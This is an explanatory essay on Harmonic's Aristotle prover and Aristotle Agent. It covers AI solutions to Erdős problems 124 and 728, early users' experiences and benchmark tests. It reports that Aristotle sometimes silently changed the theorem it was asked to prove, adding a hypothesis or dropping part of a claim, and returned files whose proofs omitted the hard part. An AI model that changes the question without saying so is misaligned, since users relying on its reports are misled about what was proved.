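Competition organizers choose problems they already know how to solve, so even a perfect Olympiad score can't show that a system finds new mathematics. From autumn 2025, people tried Aristotle and other AI systems on the Erdős problems instead. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website. The list held nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025, when Bloom added a comment section that soon attracted professionals, students and hobbyists. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the list became an informal benchmark.

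Most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. They are also fairly easy to state in Lean because Mathlib already defines the objects involved. Kevin Buzzard contrasted them with the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture in the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). That conjecture, a famous open problem, equates two quantities attached to a curve, and Mathlib defined neither at the time. Many Erdős problems already had Lean statements in a collection of open conjectures started by Google DeepMind.

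The problems vary widely in difficulty, and "open" on Bloom's site may only mean that nobody has looked at the problem. Some had already been solved, but the solutions had been forgotten. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find such solutions to ten problems. According to Scientific American, AI tools have helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through this kind of literature search.

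### Problem 124 and Brown's criterion

Problem 124 is about building whole numbers out of powers. Choose a few different bases d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, and list all the powers of each base, starting with d⁰ = 1. The aim is to write whole numbers as sums of these powers, using each entry in the list at most once. The bases must satisfy a condition that keeps the powers from being too sparse:

```
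1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1
```

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet it, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on, with a separate 1 for each base. For example, 15 is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1.

Brown's criterion, a known result, settles this version. It concerns lists of positive whole numbers in increasing order, with repeats allowed. If the list starts with 1 and each later term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list.

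To see why, suppose the entries so far add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. Adding a new entry x to these sums gives every number from x to x + S. If x is at most S + 1, the two ranges leave no gap, so the entries now make every number from 0 to x + S. Repeating this step reaches every number.

It remains to check that the powers meet the criterion. Let x be the next entry in the merged list. For each base d, let dᵉ be the smallest power not yet listed. Since the list is in order, dᵉ is at least x. The powers of d already listed are 1, d, …, dᵉ⁻¹, and they add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over all the bases gives

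```
S ≥ (x − 1) · (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ x − 1
```

so x is at most S + 1, as the criterion requires.

The original question, which Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li posed in a 1996 paper, is harder. Each list of powers may start at a higher exponent, which removes the 1s, and the goal is to make every number beyond some point. Without the 1s, the bases 3, 4 and 7 can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Brown's criterion no longer applies, because the list doesn't start with 1. The bases must also have no common factor, since even bases, for instance, could never produce an odd number.

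Erdős repeated the question in two problem collections in 1997, but allowed the 1s and left out the condition on common factors. In a comment that Mindplex quotes, Terence Tao said Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody seems to have noticed until Aristotle proved this version.

### How people received the result

Boris Alexeev, whom Mindplex describes as a Harmonic mathematician, ran Aristotle on the problem in late November 2025 and had a Lean proof within hours. Alexeev wrote on the problem's page that, as far as he could tell, the Lean statement faithfully expressed a stronger version of the conjecture given there. Tenev announced the result on X, named the 1996 paper as the problem's source, and wrote that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

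Bloom replied that the 1996 paper poses the harder question. In Nguyễn's thread he added that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he considered the problem about as hard as a competition problem, and would not have been surprised if it had appeared in a competition and therefore in Aristotle's training data. He also objected to the idea that people had spent the three decades it was open trying to solve it. He had put the problem on the site without trying it himself. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it in 1997.

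However, the easy argument does not appear in the 1996 paper, which Bloom took as a weak sign that its four authors had overlooked it. Another user of the site recalled thinking briefly about the problem without seeing the connection. So Aristotle found something a few capable people had missed, though probably none of them had tried for long.

Before the assessment came in, Buzzard had listed two things to check: that the Lean statement represents Erdős's idea, and that the literature contains no earlier solution. Problem 124 shows how difficult the first check can be. The Lean statement matched the problem on the website, and the website matched the 1997 collections, but Erdős himself had left out the hypothesis when he restated the problem. Bloom planned to keep the harder version open on the site. Alexeev agreed, and said Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

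Within days, forum users reported that Aristotle had also solved problem 481. Bloom placed both problems at the easy end of the list and expected AI systems to have nothing new to offer on almost all the others for now. Joseph Myers suggested that a fairer test would be to run an AI system on every statement in the DeepMind collection and publish all the successes, failures and misstatements it found. Such a test would measure how often the system fails, which is hard to judge from isolated successes.

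### Problem 728: GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted what they thought was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an open Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Their next candidate, problem 728, held up better.

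The problem is to find how large k = a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Erdős's wording allowed trivial answers in which a and b are very large. The version now on Bloom's site requires both numbers to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for a fixed small ε. The AI systems proved that, for any constants 0 < c₁ < c₂, there are infinitely many examples in which k lies between c₁ log n and c₂ log n (Sothanaphan, 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*).

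The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The task is then to find m such that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p.

For m = 4 and k = 2, the two numbers are C(6, 2) = 15 and C(8, 4) = 70, and 15 does not divide 70 because only 15 is a multiple of 3. Doubling 4 in base 3 (11 + 11 = 22) produces no carries, so 70 has no factor of 3. For m = 5 and k = 2, the numbers are 21 and 252, and 252 = 12 × 21. Doubling 5 in base 3 (12 + 12 = 101) produces two carries, so 252 has two factors of 3, and 21 has only one.

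A suitable m has to work for every prime at once. Primes larger than 2k take care of themselves: if a power pʲ divides one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k, then the last j digits of m in base p are all large enough to cause a carry. For the smaller primes, the proof counts failures among all m between M and 2M, with k about as large as log M. There are two ways to fail:

- m has too few large digits in base p, and so too few carries. Across the whole range the digits behave like random draws. If μ is the expected number of large digits, a standard estimate called a Chernoff bound shows that only about a fraction e^(−μ/8) of the numbers have less than half as many.
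- An unusually high power of p divides one of m + 1, …, m + k. This is rare, because it fixes the remainder that m leaves on division by that power.

Added up over all the small primes, the failures do not fill the range, so some m works.

The argument is substantive, but Carl Pomerance had already used the same digit-based method to show that, for any fixed k, n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n. The new proof lets k grow with n and uses a different divisor. When forum users contacted Pomerance, he replied on 11 January that a modification of his earlier argument should give a similar result. He then wrote a note covering gaps up to about exp(0.8·√log n), which is eventually far larger than any multiple of log n. Tao had already observed that the AI's argument could also reach gaps of this kind.

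### Who did what on problem 728

According to Sothanaphan, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced the proof in two rounds. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced an Aristotle proof based on an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. The site's wording of the problem was still vague, and its users concluded that he had only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version of the problem they had now agreed on. It produced a new argument, which Aristotle formalized in Lean by 6 January.

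Some people thought at first that the second round had relied on a human's mathematical observation. Barreto said it had not, and Tao vouched for the result as autonomous. The user KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none this time.

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that an AI system "fully resolved autonomously". Tao's phrase was "more or less autonomously", and he added that it took some feedback on a first attempt and that the site's community had reconstructed the problem. Tao's phrase is more accurate, because people worked out what the question was after seeing the first answer, and Barreto then gave the model their conclusion. He and Price had also learned how to prompt GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine reports that it made little headway when told a problem was unsolved, so they led it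 to believe the problem was easier than it was.

Aristotle's contribution was closer to formalization than to discovery, but it went beyond copying. On 6 January Alexeev ran Aristotle again on its own proof to simplify it. The resulting file takes Kummer's theorem directly from Mathlib but proves the Chernoff bound through its own chain of lemmas. Sothanaphan then used ChatGPT to turn the Lean proof back into readable mathematics and checked the text by hand. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro cracks an Erdos problem on its own* similarly credits GPT-5.2 Pro with producing the proof and Aristotle with translating it.

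| Human step | Problem 124 | Problem 728 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alexeev, from Bloom's site | Barreto and Price, from Bloom's site |
| Stating it formally | People wrote the Lean statement; Alexeev vouched for it | Site users fixed the meaning in English; Sothanaphan does not say who wrote the Lean statement |
| Supplying the proof idea | Nobody; Aristotle found it | Nobody; GPT-5.2 Pro found it |
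| Intervening during the work | None reported | Barreto asked for a stronger argument and ran Aristotle again |
| Judging the result | Bloom and others identified it as the easier version | Site users first judged it partial; KoishiChan searched the literature; Tao and others accepted the final version |

By this count, Aristotle was more independent on problem 124 but had an easier task. Later in January, Tao described the same trade-off across the Erdős problems. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. AI systems could also improve existing solutions, for instance by completing a partial one. The moderately complicated and novel results came from people and AI tools working together. The difficult research papers were still mostly human work, with AI helping on secondary tasks such as code and references.

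AI systems solved two related problems, 729 and 401, on 10 and 11 January. Sothanaphan shows that one general theorem, extracted from the proof of 728, covers all three, so the three solutions are weaker evidence of range than solutions to unrelated problems would be. Soon afterwards, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model's answer, though Tao found its proof "rather different" from them.

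These successes came from a much larger number of attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts with a success rate of one to two percent in early 2026. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the harder Erdős problems are still a demanding test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems that Bloom picked for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AI models given a budget of $300 per problem, solved 3% and had to give each solution in Lean. By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark.

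### The promise of "no hallucinations"

In 2025 Harmonic also promised that Aristotle would produce "no hallucinations", the confident falsehoods that language models often generate. There is a good case for this with proofs, because the kernel rejects any false step, even though the model inside Aristotle can invent a lemma or leave a gap in an argument, as it did at the Olympiad. This check matters most when a result looks too good to be true. Bloom wrote that he would normally have suspected such a short proof of problem 124 of overlooking a subtlety, but that the Lean proof settled the matter. In the first days of problem 728, the site's users argued over what the question meant, but they could rely on Lean to check the proof.

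The slogan is slightly inaccurate even here, because two of Aristotle's Olympiad proofs relied on compiled computations that the kernel did not repeat. Problem 124 shows a larger limit. The proof was valid, and its formal statement matched a question Erdős had asked, but Tenev's post would have led readers to believe that Aristotle had settled the 1996 conjecture, which it had not. The kernel could not catch this error because it was in the English announcement. Even a flawless Lean proof of problem 333 would have come nearly 50 years after the problem was first solved.

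Harmonic does acknowledge the condition when it explains its method, saying that a proof in Lean is correct beyond doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". Alexeev, too, readily accepted that the 1996 problem was still open. But the phrase "no hallucinations" leaves out the condition, and users who can't read Lean can't check for themselves whether it has been met.

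## October 2025 to February 2026: what early users could and could not do

Most people who tried Aristotle in these months wanted something more modest than the Erdős results that made the news, such as a proof of a lemma for their own Lean project. On 8 October 2025 Harmonic opened sign-ups for an application programming interface (API), a service that users reach through a program on their own computer. The user sent a Lean file containing one or more `sorry` placeholders, and the program uploaded it along with any project files it relied on. Aristotle then searched for proofs on Harmonic's servers and returned the file with some or all of the gaps filled. Yury Kudryashov, who works at Harmonic and helps maintain Mathlib, called it "a black box that produces proofs" in *Discussion thread for Aristotle API* (2025). Around 20 November Harmonic added a mode that accepts English or LaTeX and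 writes the formal statement as well as the proof.

Harmonic admitted people from a waiting list in batches, and by 15 October it had let in about a third of those who had signed up. On 10 January, Sharpe (2026) reported in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone* that anyone could sign up and start at once. The API was free, but Harmonic stored every query. The first terms of use barred users from developing competing products, apparently forever and even if they didn't use the API to do so. Harmonic changed the terms on 23 October after forum users objected.

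Aristotle could be awkward to set up. Kevin Buzzard needed more than an hour of help from the forum before the program ran on his Mac. In *aristotle task for command palette*, Morrison (2025) proposed adding a command to Mathlib's editor settings that would send the current file to Aristotle. Oliver Nash, who had found Aristotle useful, supported this, but others did not think Mathlib should maintain a link to a company's tool.

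### What worked

On the first day, Chris Hughes reported in *Sign Up for the Aristotle API!* (2025) that Aristotle had proved the formula for the volume of a simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle. Hughes had tried to prove it in Lean and failed. If the corners are the origin and the points at distance 1 along each axis, the volume is 1/n!, so the triangle has area 1/2 and the tetrahedron has volume 1/6. In the same thread, Harmonic's Alexander Meiburg linked four raw Aristotle outputs, two of which had gone into Mathlib after some cleanup.

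Other users had mixed results. For one, Aristotle filled several gaps in about 20 minutes. Another, Ryan Smith, called the system "hit or miss" because it closed some rather involved gaps but failed on others that need only a couple of lines. Chen Ling submitted a faulty statement related to Schur numbers. Aristotle explained the mistake, proposed a corrected statement and proved it in more than 450 lines. The corrected theorem is that for any number of colours there is an N such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to N, three different numbers of the same colour satisfy a + b = c.

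The most ambitious experiment in Kudryashov's thread was Kim Morrison's attempt to formalize a textbook, Gorenstein's *Finite Groups*, without reading it. Anthropic's model Claude extracted the theorems and proofs from the PDF. Aristotle received them one at a time, along with the Lean files from earlier items. Claude then decided whether each result was good enough to keep and tidied it, so it was already doing much of an agent's job. By 10 December the pipeline had handled everything up to Theorem 2.13 in the first chapter, except for the proofs in Theorem 2.7. Morrison warned that this was standard preliminary material and that success might drop sharply in the next chapter.

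The English mode needed more supervision. Siddhartha Gadgil wanted a theorem giving conditions under which an equation has a solution near an approximate one, and sent Aristotle a proof written by ChatGPT. After a day and a half, Aristotle returned a valid Lean proof with an extra hypothesis that limited the theorem to spaces of equal dimension. Gadgil discovered this only by checking the statement with ChatGPT's help. Alex Best of Harmonic replied that ChatGPT had confused left and right inverses, and that its argument needed the hypothesis. Aristotle had repaired a real error, but had not proved the theorem Gadgil wanted. A later run dropped the hypothesis but proved only that a sequence of approximations converges, without stating that the limit solves the equation.

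Yoh Tanimoto gave Aristotle a lemma from one of his own papers. Aristotle translated "for sufficiently large M" as "there exists M", which is a weaker claim. Tanimoto corrected the Lean statement, but Aristotle twice failed to prove it. It succeeded after he rewrote the LaTeX to spell out the order of the quantifiers.

### The Pólya–Szegő test

*From 2.8% to 100%* (2026) tested Aristotle on a larger scale, with problems from *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, a 1925 collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. General-purpose models had reasoned correctly in ordinary language about at least 95% of the problems but had produced complete Lean proofs for only 2.8%. In the new test, the language model DeepSeek V3.2 drafted a formal statement of each problem, and Aristotle corrected and proved it. By 12 January 2026, all 80 problems submitted had complete proofs.

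Problem 112 is typical of the simpler repairs. The task is to prove that the real part of ā·e^(iφ) equals |a|·cos(φ − arg a), where a is a complex number, ā is its conjugate and φ is real. DeepSeek's draft used the wrong Lean names for the conjugate and the absolute value. Aristotle replaced both and added a three-line proof.

The jump from 2.8% to 100% overstates the improvement. Another 238 problems had yet to be submitted, and the report does not explain how its author chose the first 80. "Verified" also meant only that Lean accepted the proof. In March the same author, the GitHub user igorrivin, checked whether the formal statements matched the problems. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reported that Aristotle produced complete proofs for 97.6% of 823 problems, but that only 67.3% of the formal statements matched.

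One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a scale, can balance any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that a way exists but left out the claim that it is unique. Another was to find the number of solutions to an equation. Aristotle proved helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem. A file like this can be free of `sorry` only because the hard part is missing.

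The 67.3% figure is approximate. igorrivin was promoting a rival pipeline, which scored 97.4%, and does not say which version of Aristotle was tested or how the statements were judged. A related test from three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (igorrivin, 2026), used Claude as the judge and found that 64 of 317 problem texts were corrupted, for instance by scanning errors. Still, the examples match what Gadgil and Tanimoto encountered. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote correct statements for 85.2% of the 823 problems, so Aristotle's strength at this point was more in proving statements than in translating problems into Lean.

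### An old version of Lean

Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and a file written for one version often fails in another. Aristotle first used a preliminary release of Lean 4.20 and a copy of Mathlib from May 2025. By December it had moved to Lean 4.24, which it used through February.

This kept Aristotle out of projects that follow the latest version. When Buzzard tried it on his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in December, it could not find the project's own files. Harmonic said this was caused by a bug on its side. But Lawrence Wu of Harmonic said in Kudryashov's thread that it was most reliable to keep a separate branch of the project that matched Aristotle's version. Buzzard updated the project about once a week, and the updates often broke things.

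In *Aristotle as solver for mu_pnt and mu_pnt_alt*, de Groot (2026), a newcomer to Lean, used Aristotle to prove two consequences of the prime number theorem for a shared project. The proofs worked in Lean 4.24, but the project used 4.26, and de Groot called converting them "more than tedious".

### Long proofs and empty replies

Kudryashov had warned users at the launch that "Aristotle aims to close the goal by any means available", and said they should understand and clean up its proofs before offering them to Mathlib. Sharpe gave a small example, a proof that the entropy function is continuous. The manual proof uses two tactics, one to unfold the definition and one to prove continuity automatically. Aristotle proved that each term is continuous, then that the sum is, and then converted the result back into the original statement. Achim agreed that the short version looked much better.

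Many complaints were about `aesop`, an automatic tactic that people normally use to finish a goal. Aristotle also used it to tidy up halfway through proofs, so a later change to the tactic's rules could break everything after it. Harmonic stopped this mid-proof use on 20 December. Aristotle also left `exact?` commands in finished proofs, which make Lean search for a lemma each time it checks the file. Morrison wrote a script to clean up such defects, and regretted that the textbook proofs were "merely true". Chen Ling had a correct proof of the colouring theorem but still had "no idea about the proof".

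Members of the prime number theorem project disagreed about De Groot's contribution. Two of its lemmas needed four times Lean's default limit on computation. Alastair Irving objected to adding so much untidy code, and said that AI often proves theorems from scratch when they are already in Mathlib. Terence Tao expected heavy use of AI in part of the project, and suggested accepting slow proofs for now and shortening them later.

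Users learned little from failed runs. Davis (2026), in *Aristotle Partial Results*, wrote in late February that on hard problems Aristotle usually "gives up" and returns the submitted statement, still unproved, with a comment that Aristotle generated the file. Davis asked Harmonic to return what the system had tried and what had failed. In January, two of De Groot's runs each lasted about a day and ended with the status "Failed" and no output file. One had shown 96% for hours, but Meiburg had already called the percentage only a "best guess".

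In January, however, some requests that ran out of budget came back with partial work and an invitation to resubmit it. One user received 822 lines this way, but the second run started over without using them. *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (Lau, 2026) describes a run from around May that still left the main theorem unproved, but produced four proved lemmas and a written summary of the missing step.

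### Monticone's workaround

*How I use Aristotle* (Monticone, 2026) is the most detailed account of using Aristotle on a live project. Pietro Monticone contributed to the same project as de Groot, the PNT+ Project, which aims to formalize the prime number theorem, with an error estimate, and related results (*PrimeNumberTheoremAnd*). By February 2026 the project used a preliminary release of Lean 4.28 and several packages that did not exist for Lean 4.24, so contributors could not submit its files to Aristotle unchanged.

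Monticone had ties to Harmonic, so he was not an independent user. His GitHub profile already listed "Formal Mathematics at Harmonic" when ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data on open-source software, recorded it on 25 February 2025. The tie therefore began at least seven months before the API opened. His social media profile also named Harmonic in autumn 2025, when the company supported a Lean conference he was announcing. Even with these ties, he needed the following procedure.

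1. Monticone kept a separate branch of the project fixed at Lean 4.24. He updated it from the main project when he had time, and asked for help with this.
2. For each file he wanted to submit, he ran a script that made a converted copy. It simplified the imports and moved the project's informal proof notes into comments under the heading "PROVIDED SOLUTION", where Aristotle could read them. One such note names two lemmas to use and an earlier proof to imitate.
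3. The script also replaced every finished proof with `admit`. In Lean this is another placeholder for a missing proof, but Aristotle ignored it and worked only on the gaps marked `sorry`.
4. A second script made a copy of the file for each remaining gap, changed all the other gaps to `admit`, and sent each copy as a separate job. A file with 12 gaps became 12 jobs, which reduced the wait.
5. Monticone collected the results, checked them and put them back into the project by hand.

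For a file with one finished lemma and two gaps, the conversion looks like this:

| Lemma | Project file | Converted file | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | finished proof | `admit` | `admit` | `admit` |
| B | `sorry` | `sorry` | `sorry` | `admit` |
| C | `sorry` | `sorry` | `admit` | `sorry` |

A Lean proof can use only lemmas that come earlier in the file, and each job can use those as if they were proved. If a job uses lemma B to prove C and B turns out to be false, the project can't use that proof of C.

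Morrison was surprised that Monticone had not automated the last stage. Monticone admitted that he had been "stupidly doing that part manually", and said he reported the manual effort with each contribution. Like de Groot's proofs, the returned proofs also had to work in the project's newer version of Lean.

People therefore took part at all five steps. Project members chose the theorems, stated them in Lean and often supplied the proof strategy. Monticone divided up the work, then checked and merged the results. Aristotle's task was to prove the formal statements it was given, and it could work on many in parallel.

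### Limits for an agent to remove

To work on a live project without this much help, an agent would have to remove these limits:

- **Fixed version:** Aristotle ran one older version of Lean and Mathlib, whatever version the project used.
- **Narrow view of the project:** It could use only results that the submitted file already imported, directly or through other files. If a useful lemma was elsewhere in the project, Aristotle did not know it existed.
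- **All or nothing:** If one theorem contained several gaps, Aristotle returned proofs for none of them unless it could fill them all. Meiburg advised users to split such theorems into smaller ones.
- **No contact during a run:** Users could not see intermediate work or correct a misunderstanding. They could not even cancel a job until Harmonic released a new version of the program on 26 January 2026.
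- **Little to learn from failure:** Many failed runs returned the original file or nothing at all.
- **Unexplained changes to the question:** In the English mode, Aristotle could add a hypothesis or drop part of a claim without making this clear. After Gadgil's case, Best said Harmonic would try to have it explain such changes.
- **Untidy code:** People had to shorten and repair proofs before a shared library would accept them.
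- **No project management:** A person or another AI system had to split the work into jobs, check the results and merge them.

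## March 2026: the launch of Aristotle Agent and its claims

On Tuesday 17 March 2026 Vlad Tenev wrote on X: "Say hello to the world's first autonomous mathematician ... and he's free (for now)!" (The date comes from press coverage, including aiwereld.nl's *Harmonic lanceert gratis autonome wiskunde AI Aristotle Agent lost complexe problemen op* (2026), which appeared two days later.) Behind the slogan were seven more specific claims about Aristotle Agent, and several of them were already true of the earlier prover:

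- It takes a problem in plain English and returns a formal proof. Harmonic had said the same of Aristotle in 2024, and API users had had an English mode since November 2025.
- It works for up to 24 hours without help. Some earlier runs had also lasted about a day.
- It edits files and works inside Lean projects. This was mostly new. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) describes an Aristotle that fills in the proofs of lemmas and leaves the rest of the code alone.
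- It writes "repo-quality" code, which some users had merged into their projects unchanged. Harmonic's product page now calls the code "library-ready" and says that leaders of large formalization projects increasingly accept it without changes. It gives no figures.
- It ranks first on ProofBench, a test of formal mathematics from the company Vals AI. Eco's *What Is the Harmonic Aristotle API?*, a guide by a blockchain company, puts the lead at 15 percentage points.
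- People can use it on the web, from the command line or through the API.
- It is free for now, as the API had been since October 2025.

So the main new features were the editing of whole projects and the promise of long unattended work.

### From one file to a whole project

The change is visible in the commands that users type. erdos-banger's *Harmonic Aristotle (Vendor Notes)*, written for a project that connects Aristotle to other software, records the earlier form, and Eco gives the newer one. In shortened form:

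```
aristotle prove-from-file Problem006.lean
aristotle submit "Fill in all sorries" --project-dir ./my-lean-project
```

The first command names a Lean file with gaps in it, and the second gives an instruction in English and a folder. With the folder, Aristotle can in principle find a useful lemma anywhere in the project, whereas the earlier prover had access only to what the submitted file imported. Another command, `aristotle formalize paper.tex`, sends a whole paper in LaTeX.

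An agent also takes over decisions that used to fall to the user. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), a paper on combinatorics, describes the older way of working. The researchers wrote or refined an informal argument, had Aristotle update the Lean files from it, and tidied the result. When they noticed gaps that looked solvable, they started a separate run to fill them, then repeated the process. The prover only had to prove the statement it was given, whereas an agent also has to decide what to state next, which file to put it in, and whether to repair a failing approach or drop it.

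Harmonic does not appear to have published a technical account of how Aristotle Agent does this. The paper by Achim and colleagues came out five months before the launch and describes the earlier system. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who present a rival agent in *LeanMarathon*, say they have "no clues" about the harness behind Aristotle or two other commercial systems. A language model may now plan the work, edit the files and call the older proof search as one of its tools, or the agent may write whole proofs and revise them, as Seed-Prover does. Nothing Harmonic has released shows which design it uses.

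### One request, from English to Lean

The best record of a single request comes from Lau, who published the prompt, the Lean files and Aristotle's closing summary from a run in about May 2026. Aristotle failed to prove the main theorem, but the record shows both the user's input and Aristotle's output.

Lau chose the last problem of the 2009 Olympiad. A grasshopper starts at 0 and makes n jumps to the right, each a different whole number in length. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the final landing point is not one of them. The task is to prove that the jumps can be ordered so that the grasshopper never lands on a forbidden point. Contestants averaged 0.168 points out of 7 on it, the lowest average of that year's six problems.

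The prompt stated the problem in English and added eight requirements, such as giving a complete proof and not citing the result as known. It contained no Lean. One requirement gave a mild hint by covering what to do "if using a maximality, exchange, or graph-theoretic argument", and Aristotle later used maximality and exchange.

Aristotle wrote the formal statement itself and made it slightly more general than the original, allowing any forbidden set with fewer than n points, including sets that contain 0. Both changes are harmless because the more general theorem implies the one Lau asked for, but a user would have to read the Lean to find that out.

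The proof attempt scores each ordering by adding up the landing points that are not forbidden. With jumps of 1, 2 and 3, and with 1 and 3 forbidden, the order 1, 2, 3 lands on 1, 3 and 6. Only 6 is allowed, so the score is 6. Swapping the first two jumps changes only the first landing point, from 1 to 2, and raises the score to 8. Then swapping the last two jumps gives 2, 3, 1, which lands on 2, 5 and 6, avoiding both forbidden points and scoring 13.

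Suppose an ordering has the highest possible score but still lands on a forbidden point before the end. Swapping the jump that lands there with the next one changes only that landing point. The new point must also be forbidden, because otherwise the score would rise above the maximum. Aristotle proved this in Lean, along with three supporting lemmas about partial sums.

To finish the proof, Aristotle had to show that such swaps produce at least n different forbidden points, which would be a contradiction because there are fewer than n. This takes careful counting because different swaps may lead to the same point, and Aristotle did not manage it. It named the missing step in its summary but did not state it as a separate lemma in the Lean file, where the proof of the main theorem is just `sorry`. Someone who supplied the counting argument would still have to assemble the proof.

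| Stage | What Lau's files document | What one can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The final Lean version | Aristotle drafted it and revised it until Lean accepted it |
| Plan | An argument by swapping neighbouring jumps | Aristotle considered or tried other plans first |
| Proof | Four finished lemmas and an unproved main theorem | It tested each lemma in Lean as it went, perhaps with its older search |
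| End of the run | About eight hours of work and a summary of the gap | It ran out of budget, or judged that it could not finish |

The returned project included the Lean files, the configuration files that fix the Lean and Mathlib versions, and the summary. A successful run would presumably return the same kind of folder without the `sorry`. Returning an incomplete proof is more useful than returning the files unchanged, as earlier failed runs did. It also contradicts Eco's statement that Aristotle returns nothing unless it has a valid proof. Someone who believed that statement and saw that the project compiled could assume the grasshopper theorem had been proved.

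### What the long runs produced

Twenty-four hours is an upper limit, and most requests take far less time. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), on a result in mathematical physics, reports 214 submissions to Aristotle with a median turnaround of 19 minutes. Disproving a statement took 29 minutes, while files returned with a `sorry` still in them typically took 5.6 hours. The paper appeared in the month of the launch, so these submissions probably went mostly to the earlier prover.

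Zhang and colleagues tested Aristotle on much longer jobs. They gave it the LaTeX source of two recent research papers on Erdős problems, along with the theorems to formalize, and let it run until it stopped. On the first paper, about irrational sums, Aristotle worked for 40 hours over seven turns and produced 751 lines of Lean, with gaps for the paper's two deepest results. On the second, about problem 1196, it ran four times over 24 hours and returned a 24-line file whose only theorem was unproved. In its report on that job, Aristotle cited Math Inc.'s existing formalization of the result as a sign that such work "typically requires a dedicated team effort".

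These turns averaged about six hours each, so even 40 hours of work was a series of shorter runs, and someone presumably had to start each one. Aristotle can clearly work unattended for hours, but the test casts doubt on how much the extra hours help when the central part of a paper is difficult.

LeanMarathon, Zhang and colleagues' system, completed both formalizations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aristotle on the first paper, because LeanMarathon's developers had redesigned it after studying how an earlier version failed on that paper over about twelve days. They also do not say which version of Aristotle they used. Still, Aristotle had the same inputs and completed neither formalization.

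LeanMarathon's explanation for why long runs fail probably applies to any agent of this kind. The parts of a formalization depend on each other, so a wrong definition early on can spoil hours of later work, even though Lean accepts every line. A single agent also tends to be overconfident about its own output, and once it has drifted from the intended theorem, it rarely returns to it. LeanMarathon therefore splits the job among four kinds of agent with limited permissions. One of them checks that the target theorems mean what the paper meant before any other agent tries to prove them. Harmonic may have built something similar into Aristotle Agent, but it has not said so.

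### What "autonomous" covers

The clearest definition of the word comes from people who used Aristotle to solve eight open problems in group theory. van Doorn, Judin and colleagues (2026), in *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*, call a solution autonomous if Aristotle developed the proof strategy "without human guidance about which mathematical steps to take". (One of the four authors is Pietro Monticone, who has ties to Harmonic.)

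This definition covers only the third of the five human steps, supplying the proof idea. The authors openly report their role in the others. They curated the project, monitored Aristotle's work and stepped in when it needed clarification. They also rewrote the Lean proofs as ordinary mathematics and sent both versions to the Notebook's editors, the people who had posed the problems, and reviewers.

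This is a reasonable use of the word, and a mathematician who solved a problem on those terms would get credit for it. But it is much narrower than "autonomous mathematician" suggests. It also does not distinguish the agent from the earlier prover, which met the same standard on Erdős problem 124 in November 2025, though that problem was easy.

### Was it the first?

Other systems had done parts of the same job before 17 March. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls Google DeepMind's AlphaProof the pioneer among agents that learn to prove theorems in Lean by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean.

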